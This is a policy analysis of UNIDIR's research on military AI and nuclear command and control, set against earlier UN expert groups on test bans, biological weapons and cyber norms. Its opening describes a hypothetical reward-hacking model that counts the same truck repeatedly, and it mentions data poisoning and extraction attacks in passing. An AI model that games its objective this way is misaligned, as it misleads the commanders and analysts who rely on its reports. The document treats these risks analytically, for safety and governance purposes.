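Safety failures often arise because designers have not specified exactly what the software should do. In one of Puscas's hypothetical examples, a model rewarded for each military truck it detects learns to circle a small area and report the same truck repeatedly. Engineers call this reward hacking, because the model maximises its score without doing the intended job.

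That one fault could create risks in several of the categories. If an analyst trusted the inflated count, a commander might conclude that a rival was massing forces and put his own on alert, and the rival might then do the same. Better testing could catch the fault, training could make the analyst more sceptical, and a call between the two governments could stop the rival from putting its forces on alert.

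The cybersecurity category covers attacks that aim to extract information from a model, make it give wrong answers or stop it from working. Extracting information can include finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. In principle, a state could use that technique to learn which of its own missile tests a rival had observed.

Puscas also distinguishes accidental escalation, which results from a mistake such as the incorrect use of a weapon, from inadvertent escalation, which results from a deliberate act whose significance the attacker misjudges. A strike on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could be inadvertent escalation even if all the software, including any AI, worked perfectly.

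### What the taxonomy covers on nuclear weapons

Nuclear risks take up about four of the 57 pages before the bibliography. Puscas expected early warning to be the most attractive use of AI but warned that software might misclassify a rival's actions as preparations for war and lead commanders to raise the alert level.

She thought nuclear-weapon states would be slow to put AI into command and control, because the technology was too vulnerable and unpredictable. She thought they were more likely to use it in delivery systems such as uncrewed aircraft. The first forecast has held only in part. By 2025 US Strategic Command had told Congress that it wanted AI to speed up human decisions, but no state has announced that it will let software order a launch.

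Puscas also described a nuclear risk that does not involve military computers. During a crisis, a state could use fabricated videos or messages to influence public debate in a rival country and pressure its leaders. The same material could enter intelligence reports, because analysts rely heavily on public sources. A rule that covered only software inside NC3 would not prevent either outcome.

Puscas describes a hypothetical incident in which an air-defence system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack and begins launching interceptors eight seconds later. Other states' warning systems detect the interceptors, and their leaders may order a counter-attack. The initial error resembles the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983. The escalation is less convincing, because officers could probably distinguish short-range interceptors from ballistic missiles,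 and Puscas does not explain why their checks would fail.

In her more extreme version, someone corrupts the data of an autonomous platform built for retaliation, which then mistakes a rocket test for an attack and launches a nuclear weapon. This illustrates how data poisoning and automation could combine, but it assumes a fully automatic launcher that no state has acknowledged having.

These pages contain little new evidence. Puscas relied mainly on published studies, including work by SIPRI and the Institute for Security and Technology, and noted that governments do not disclose how far they have put AI into NC3. Her contribution was to place nuclear risks in the same framework as faults and attacks that also affect conventional forces. A delegation from a state without nuclear weapons can recognise many of those problems from its own experience.

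### The 2025 submission and road map

UNIDIR presented some of this work to governments again in 2025, when it answered the General Assembly's call for views on military AI under resolution 79/239. Its submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, was a ten-step road map by six of its researchers, including Persi Paoli, Afina and Puscas. One step was for UN members collectively, two were for regional organisations and seven were for national governments. The submission's list of ways to attack AI systems came partly from the 2023 taxonomy.

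The most ambitious step is a UN process on military AI as a whole. States would agree on principles for responsible use, develop them into voluntary norms, adopt confidence-building measures, consult companies and researchers, and train officials from countries with less expertise. The six researchers argue that separate talks on subjects such as cyber operations and autonomous weapons leave gaps that hostile actors could exploit. They add that states could carry out each part of the process on its own and still negotiate binding rules for particular uses.

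As part of the UN, UNIDIR has an institutional interest in a bigger UN role. The argument about gaps is still reasonable, since specialised talks could each leave out a conventional data system that also informs nuclear decisions. But a general process would need the cooperation of the United States, which objects to the UN dealing with military "superintelligence" at all.

The national steps are more practical, and a government could take them without waiting for its rivals. They include a strategy for AI in defence, permanent bodies to review projects, training, and better control of data. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend repeatedly reviewing systems that learn, because their behaviour can change after they are first approved. They also warn that a system that performs well in a desert may not perform well in snow.

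What counts as the "military domain" varies by country. Some countries use soldiers for policing, border control or disaster relief, while others largely confine them to defence and combat. Persi Paoli and colleagues list these different operations rather than impose a definition, and recommend rules flexible enough to fit them. This approach keeps more governments in the discussion, but it leaves open whether a given rule applies to, for example, an army's border cameras.

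Persi Paoli and colleagues discuss nuclear weapons mainly in one paragraph of a box on weapons of mass destruction. There they concede that secrecy makes detailed discussion of AI in NC3 "speculative to a degree". They also write that several nuclear-armed states have declared no plans to integrate AI into nuclear decision-making. This statement is hard to reconcile with US Strategic Command's stated plans, unless "decision-making" means only the final choice to launch. Readers who think it also covers warning and advice would be too reassured.

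### Conferences, the Centre and the forum

Besides publishing, UNIDIR started a roundtable on AI, security and ethics in 2024 and held its first Global Conference on the same subjects in March 2025. More than 500 people attended in Geneva and another 6,000 followed online. UNIDIR (2026) notes that it held the conference before the deadline for sending views under resolution 79/239, so participants could use the discussions in their submissions.

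The second conference took place in Geneva on 18 and 19 June 2026. UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security the day before it began. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Giacomo Persi Paoli, head of its technology programme, named the Centre's first research subjects as AI agents, proliferation, and effects that cross from one field to another, such as from cyber to biological security. He also promised guidance for national defence strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms.

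The Centre is largely a new structure for existing work. It brings together all of UNIDIR's work on AI and security, and most of the eight people UNIDIR lists on the Centre's team, including Puscas and Yasmin Afina, belong to the technology programme. An advisory council gives expert advice, and a consultative forum is open to governments, companies, international organisations, universities and campaigners. The forum could give officials a place to continue discussions between summits, which are usually a year or more apart.

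UNIDIR planned to launch the forum on 22 October 2026. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that it would work on three subjects:

- a voluntary framework for companies that design and develop military AI;
- a lexicon for terms such as "autonomy", "safety" and "security";
- the use of AI by armed groups to plan and supply operations.

UNIDIR has been developing the industry framework with the UN human rights office and presented a proposal at the summit on responsible military AI in February 2026. In October it was still consulting software developers, arms companies, subcontractors and investors. Geiss told reporters that design choices determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate lawfully, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

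For nuclear command, voluntary guidelines would work best before a contract becomes secret. A company could, for example, document how its general-purpose model behaves when data are missing, and a military customer could use that record whatever it later did with the model. Once engineers had adapted the software for a classified system, UNIDIR could not check whether they had followed the guidelines.

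The lexicon could be more directly useful to nuclear diplomacy, although none of the three terms reported so far is specific to it. People use terms such as "safety" inconsistently. In Puscas's taxonomy it covers only unintended failures, whereas politicians often use "AI safety" to mean protection against every danger, including hackers. If the lexicon also defined "decision-making", "decision support" and "oversight", delegations could tell whether a promise about nuclear decisions covered the warnings and advice that leaders receive.

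### How much of the AI work is nuclear?

UNIDIR does not appear to have published a study devoted to AI in NC3. Its most direct treatment of AI and nuclear weapons seems to be *The nuclear–AI nexus*, a ninety-minute online briefing held on 10 February 2026, ahead of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The briefing covered non-proliferation, disarmament and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. All three panellists came from outside the institute. One was Alice Saltini, who has written widely on AI in nuclear command, and another worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency. By comparison, SIPRI published an entire report on governing AI and nuclear weapons in 2025, with a section on NC3.

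Nuclear issues take up about one page in twenty of UNIDIR's two main general publications on military AI. The Centre's web page lists weapons of mass destruction among its subjects but does not specifically mention nuclear command. When Geiss presented the forum, he warned that the room for human judgement was shrinking, "including in the nuclear domain", but none of the forum's three announced subjects deals specifically with that concern.

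The institute's structure may be part of the explanation. One programme handles weapons of mass destruction and another handles technology, so AI in nuclear command belongs clearly to neither. Secrecy also makes the subject hard to research, and donors' preferences may steer researchers toward other topics.

The programme on weapons of mass destruction does work that could apply to AI. In 2025 it analysed how nuclear-armed states perceive nuclear risks. It has also developed "demonstrative verification", UNIDIR's term for ways states can produce credible information about their compliance without extensive inspection clauses in a treaty. It planned tabletop exercises for 2026 to evaluate measures for reducing nuclear risk.

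UNIDIR has helped to test a confidence-building measure, a UN directory of officials whom governments can contact about cyber incidents. It supported the directory's first simulation, in which more than 130 of these officials from some 80 states took part. A similar exercise could test a notice about a false missile warning. Officers or diplomats would receive invented messages, so nobody would have to describe a real warning system, and the organisers would record how long participants took to reply and which words they misunderstood.

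### What the five nuclear-weapon states paid

In October, Geiss said that "it" had received funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to the Boston 25 News version of the Associated Press report. There is some doubt about what "it" refers to. The preceding sentence is about the Centre, so readers would assume that all five had funded the Centre.

The accounts confirm this only for the institute as a whole. UNIDIR records contributions from all five in 2025, before the Centre existed, and says this was the fourth year in a row that all of them gave funding and support.

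| State | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $388,085 | $191,436 |
| France | $201,266 | None listed |
| United States | $149,589 | $100,000 |
| Russia | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 | None listed |
| Total | $858,940 | $391,436 |

The 2025 total was about 7% of the institute's revenue. India gave a further $15,000 and Pakistan $5,000, so seven of the nine nuclear-armed states contributed. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

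It is unconfirmed whether any of the five has given money specifically to the Centre. Some general contributions may support it indirectly, because it is part of the institute and shares its staff. But such contributions would not show that Russia or China had chosen to pay for work on military AI, which is what the reported remark suggests.

### Access and independence

These payments are too small to buy much research. At the institute's average cost per position, China's $20,000 would fund one position for about six weeks. The payments matter more as a sign that each government is willing to be associated with UNIDIR while relations between the governments are poor.

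That acceptance helps UNIDIR bring people together. Its research network on space security includes the Beijing Institute of Technology, Ural Federal University in Russia and Georgetown University in Washington. In 2025 it held four closed meetings on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Officials and experts from every country in the region attended, as did representatives of nuclear-weapon states. An institute run by one government would find such meetings much harder to arrange. These examples don't show that UNIDIR can reach the officers who run nuclear command systems.

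UNIDIR also gives smaller states access to training and briefings. It trained 47 diplomats from 44 states and delegations in its 2025 disarmament course, and it briefs all the UN's regional groups every quarter. Its yearly fellowship on AI for women diplomats drew more than 250 applications from 90 states in 2025. Delegates who understand the difference between a warning model and a language model can ask nuclear-armed states better questions, though those states may decline to answer.

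Independence is harder to judge, because donors can influence what an institute studies without changing its findings. Five European governments and Microsoft funded the programme that produced the taxonomy. Microsoft sells technology to armed forces, and in 2025 it gave $250,000, more than any nuclear-weapon state except Britain. UNIDIR now wants companies to help shape the guidelines for their own behaviour, so it should disclose which companies fund that work and which of their suggestions it accepts.

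UNIDIR's published work does not appear to promote its donors. Puscas quoted Hendrycks's complaint that nearly all AI researchers work on making the technology more capable rather than safer. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommended a UN process that the United States, another donor, was unlikely to welcome. But many European governments support UN talks on military AI, so this recommendation is weaker evidence that UNIDIR is independent of its largest donors.

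UNIDIR may depend on the nuclear-armed states more for their participation than for their money. Losing China's contribution would barely affect the budget, but losing Chinese participants would undermine UNIDIR's claim that rivals can share its research. This gives researchers a reason to describe risks in general terms and avoid accusing particular governments. The submission's paragraph on NC3 has that weakness, since it repeats the states' assurances without comparing them with published military plans.

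UNIDIR could make such comparisons without losing its impartiality by applying the same questions to all nine nuclear-armed states. A table of their public statements on warning, advice, targeting and launch would show where each government had made a promise and where it had said nothing. Officials could correct errors before publication, and UNIDIR could print their replies beside the entries. The institute's AI Policy Portal already collects national policies on AI, so the table would extend an existing method to nuclear command. It would require no access to secret systems.

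## Can shared research bring rival states closer?

The case for UN research on AI in nuclear command rests on four premises:

- Rival states lack common terms and facts about the danger.
- A neutral body can supply them.
- Common terms and facts make agreement easier.
- Agreement lowers the risk of war.

UN expert groups have worked on nuclear tests, biological weapons and cyber operations, and their record supports some of these premises better than others.

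### Disputes about facts

When governments first discussed a ban on nuclear tests, they disagreed about basic physics. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They agreed that only seismic waves would reveal a deep underground explosion. But some earthquakes would produce similar waves, so inspectors would have to visit the site to tell the difference. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that Soviet scientists expected about 20 of these ambiguous events a year, while the Americans expected up to 100. The American estimate implied up to five times as many foreign inspections.

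A later dispute concerned a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Some Soviet explosions produced such strong seismic waves that Americans suspected cheating. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The two explosions were similar in size, but a seismic station in Norway recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one, a roughly sixtyfold difference in wave size. Rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of the energy, while the older rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, and the Norwegian station was located where waves from Kazakhstan are strongest. Norwegian scientists had already found that another type of wave gave more reliable estimates. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the controversy then ended.

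Governments know little about each other's warning software, and they have not agreed on what "human control" means. But they deliberately keep some details of that software secret, and research cannot supply facts that a government is determined to hide.

### The seismologists and the test ban

The most successful UN precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which the Geneva disarmament conference set up in July 1976. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, had concluded that occasional meetings of experts would achieve nothing and that governments needed a permanent group. Johnson (2009) explains in *Unfinished Business* that non-nuclear and non-aligned states pressed for the group, partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests.

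Experts from 27 states came to at least one of the first four sessions. The United States attended from the start, and the Soviet Union and Britain soon joined. In its first report, in 1978, the group proposed a network of more than fifty seismic stations that would send data to international centres over the world's weather-reporting system. Every station would routinely send a short summary of each signal, and full recordings only on request.

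The group then tested its ideas around the world. In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged basic readings. In 1991, 60 stations in 34 countries also exchanged recordings of the waves. A third test began in 1995 with one data centre in Virginia, which cost an estimated $30 million a year. Sixty countries were taking part by the time it closed in 2000. Governments paid for their own participation, and the United States paid for the centre.

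The group's pace depended on political changes. Soviet experts were cautious for years and did not attend technical workshops outside Geneva. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador proposed in 1986 that countries exchange far more data, and Soviet experts visited the Norwegian station the following year. The United States had opposed treaty negotiations in Geneva since 1981. Johnson identifies the tipping point as the pauses in testing that the Soviet Union, France and the United States declared in 1991 and 1992.

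The preparation proved useful once negotiations opened in January 1994. Peter Marshall, a British government seismologist who had belonged to the GSE since 1976, coordinated the design of the monitoring system. He explained what each option would detect and cost, which helped delegations with few technical staff to choose. The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions.

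This history supports the premise that a neutral body can supply common facts, but it suggests that research played a modest role in producing the agreement. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor explosions as well as governments had wanted in 1963, yet negotiations on the final treaty did not begin for another quarter of a century. These accounts come from people who took part in the events. Frode Ringdal was the GSE's scientific secretary, Rodolfo Console was a member, and Rebecca Johnson had campaigned for the ban with Greenpeace. Each has some reason to stress the contribution of scientists or campaigners, but they agree on the sequence of events.

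Good evidence did not persuade everyone. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 after critics attacked its verification system, although in Johnson's view American negotiators had obtained everything essential that they wanted. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states it names have ratified it, and several still have not. Its monitoring system works nonetheless and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

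### VEREX and biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. In September 1991 its members created a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible ways of verifying compliance. According to VEREX's *Report* (1993), the group was open to every member state, met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993, and identified 21 potential measures. The US arms control agency recorded that a senior verification official led the American delegation (ACDA, 1993).

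GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, wrote during the study that it might help show how to overcome the obstacles to verification. The experts adopted their report by consensus and concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention.

The report did lead to negotiations. In September 1994 the convention's members set up another group, open to all of them, to draft a legally binding instrument. Under its mandate, reproduced in Dando and Whitby (2025), delegations were to consider the measures that VEREX had examined. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not detect cheating and would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies.

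Many diplomats blamed the new administration of George W. Bush, which distrusted multilateral treaties. But the technical problem was also much harder than detecting a nuclear explosion. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, a small laboratory can hold a dangerous quantity, and no instrument can detect the difference from another continent. Governments were also reluctant to share information. SIPRI reported at the time that only 12 of more than 130 member states had taken part in all seven rounds of a voluntary information exchange.

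Experts could agree in 1993 on what an inspection might reveal, but their consensus concealed a disagreement among their governments about whether that was worth the intrusion. This disagreement mattered more than the list of measures. Common terms helped governments start negotiating but were not enough for them to reach an agreement. In October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still listed compliance and verification among its topics.

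AI in nuclear command resembles biology more than seismology, because software is small, easy to hide and useful for many purposes.

### Cyber norms

In 2004 the UN began convening small groups of government experts from 15 to 25 states to discuss cyber operations. All five nuclear-weapon states took part each time. The first group could not agree on a report. By 2013 a later group had agreed that international law applies to states' conduct in cyberspace, and in 2015 twenty experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure.

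On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to follow that report, whose norms a Russian expert had helped to write. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Russia denied the accusation.

The next group failed to reach consensus in 2017, mainly because members disagreed about how the law of self-defence and the law of war apply. The General Assembly then set up two rival processes, one proposed by Russia and the other by the United States, and both reached consensus in 2021. Later talks produced the UN's directory of cyber contacts.

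This record is the main reason not to assume that agreement lowers risk. Governments could cite the norms after an attack, and they can use the directory to find someone to call, but neither stopped a state that expected to gain from attacking. The test ban has a better record. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996, and in the following 25 years only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced any. This is partly because a government can deny a cyberattack for years but cannot hide a nuclear test.

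| Group | Who took part | What it produced | Duration | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | Government scientists, including Americans and Soviets | A monitoring design and three worldwide tests | 20 years | The end of the Cold War and pauses in testing |
| VEREX | Experts from states in the biological weapons treaty | A consensus report on 21 measures | 18 months, then nearly seven years of negotiation | The US rejection of the protocol |
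| Cyber groups | Experts from 15 to 25 governments | Eleven voluntary norms and a shared view on law | 17 years, in six groups | Disputes over law and states' own conduct |

### Which conditions hold for nuclear command?

The GSE and VEREX both had government experts and, eventually, a negotiation that could use their work. The GSE also had data it could share, while VEREX had very little data.

Government experts matter because they know what their own states can accept. GSE members ran national seismic stations and could offer to connect them, and several later helped write the treaty. The officers who run nuclear warning systems could not speak as freely, but states could send retired commanders or scientists from weapons laboratories, who could at least tell a UN group when a proposal would not work. Without such people, the group would have to rely on public documents, as UNIDIR does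 now.

Shared data is the hardest condition to meet. The seismologists could test their network on earthquakes every day without any state revealing a nuclear secret. There is no exact equivalent for software in nuclear command, but participants could practise on space launches, commercial AI models and invented warning data.

In a test modelled on the GSE's, organisers could send every country the same recordings from imaginary sensors, a few of which show an attack. Each country would analyse them at home, using its own officers and software of its choice. It would report only whether the software raised an alarm, whether the officers agreed and how long they took. For a handful of cases that everyone wants to discuss, participants would also exchange detailed logs. This copies the seismologists' division between short summaries and full recordings.

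Countries could learn from a software exercise how often officers overrule a mistaken program and which test cases every program gets wrong. They would not learn what software other countries have installed in their command centres, since a country could use civilian software in the exercise or report false results. When the Cold War ended, researchers could compare the Norwegian station's seismic records with American and Soviet lists of nuclear tests, and according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the station had detected every test. Nobody could check the exercise's results in that way.

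States are not negotiating on AI in nuclear command, but research can start before they do. The Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) worked for more than 17 years before talks on the final Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began. If the United States, Russia and China hold the dialogue on nuclear risk that they promised in Shenzhen, they could eventually use the results there.

The GSE also had more time than UN groups usually get. Participants at a 2018 conference in Britain noted that a new UN expert group would have three meetings in one year for a subject that would take decades, according to Wilton Park's report *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018). VERTIC (2019), a London research group, proposed a longer-lived body modelled on the GSE. The General Assembly has since set up its expert group on disarmament verification, but that group deals with weapons rather than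 the software used to advise leaders.

### The gaps between UN expert bodies

Three other UN bodies deal with parts of the problem.

| Body | Members | Task | Timetable | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Assess the evidence on AI | Preliminary report in July 2026, full report in 2027 | Military uses |
| Scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war | 21 experts | Assess physical effects and consequences for society | Report in 2027 | How a war might start |
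| Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters | About 15 people whom the Secretary-General chooses | Advise the Secretary-General | Regular meetings each year | Sustained technical research of its own |

The General Assembly created the AI panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its members include scientists from the United States and China, and their task is to document where scientists agree and disagree, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026). A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai also stresses that the panel does not prescribe policy. Recording disagreement openly could avoid the weakness of the VEREX consensus, which gave governments little indication of where they would later disagree.

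The UN voted in December 2024 to create the panel on nuclear war, with France, Britain and Russia opposed. The last comparable UN study dates from the late 1980s. New findings on how smoke from burning cities would affect harvests could strengthen non-nuclear states' claim to a say in preventing a war, but they would not show whether a language model should brief a president.

Neither panel therefore covers a software mistake in an early-warning centre, which is too military for one and comes too early for the other. UNIDIR's mandate covers it, but the institute has published little on it. The Advisory Board could recommend that the Secretary-General commission a study, which would still need money and experts.

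The gap is narrower than the mandates suggest. The AI panel's preliminary report covers reliability (UN News, 2026). Evidence on how often models make things up, or how readily people believe them, applies to military officers as well as doctors. Even if the panel does not address warning systems, it could publish findings that defence ministries ought to read. The United Nations (2026) expects the AI panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel on nuclear war is due to report the same year, so delegations could consider the two reports together.

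### Unofficial dialogues and independent institutes

Rival states can also exchange ideas at meetings where nobody speaks for a government. The Pugwash Conferences have brought together scientists from opposing blocs since 1957. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to reduce the number of inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept three, but the two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1986, while the Reagan administration opposed a test ban, a US environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

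The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a similar dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Participants can try out ideas that their governments would have to reject in public, but they cannot commit anyone to them. Most countries also take no part in the dialogue. A delegate from Kenya or Peru can read a UN report but will probably never learn what retired generals discussed in Beijing.

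Independent institutes can act sooner than the UN because they do not need a resolution. In 1969 SIPRI published a study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. According to Console, the seismologists envisaged a network of 50 to 100 good stations, seven years before the GSE first met. SIPRI has again acted before the UN on AI and nuclear weapons, with the reports by Su and colleagues. But an institute can only publish a design, whereas the GSE could ask governments to connect their stations and test one.

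Governments have also combined official backing with independent authors outside the UN system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the experts who wrote it kept full control of the content. A report on AI in nuclear command could use the same arrangement if nuclear-armed states were willing to nominate advisers.

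### Does research replace decisions?

Governments that do not want to decide can ask for another study. The nuclear powers carried out hundreds of tests while the GSE met, and a delegation that opposed negotiations could point to its scientists in Geneva as proof of good faith. More than twenty years after the biological weapons protocol collapsed, UNIDIR was still publishing on how to verify biological disarmament, in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Borrie, 2022). Even António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, implied that lack of knowledge was no longer the obstacle when he launched the AI panel's report, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" and telling governments not to wait.

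Defenders of research can reply that the studies did not cause the delay. The United States opposed test-ban negotiations for its own reasons, and dissolving the GSE would not have changed its position. When politics changed, negotiators had a design that scientists had already tested, and they finished the treaty in less than three years. Such opportunities are rare and can pass quickly. If, for illustration, the chance of one arising is 5% in any year, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 64%. Preparing for one is worthwhile if the work takes a long time and costs little.

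This reply is convincing for questions that research can settle, such as how to test warning software or how often officers catch its errors. It does not justify delaying steps that need no new evidence. Russia could endorse human control over the launch decision now, and two rivals could agree to notify each other of false alarms without knowing how a neural network works. When a delegation asks for more study, others could fairly ask which finding would change its vote, and conclude that it only wants to postpone the decision if it cannot name one.
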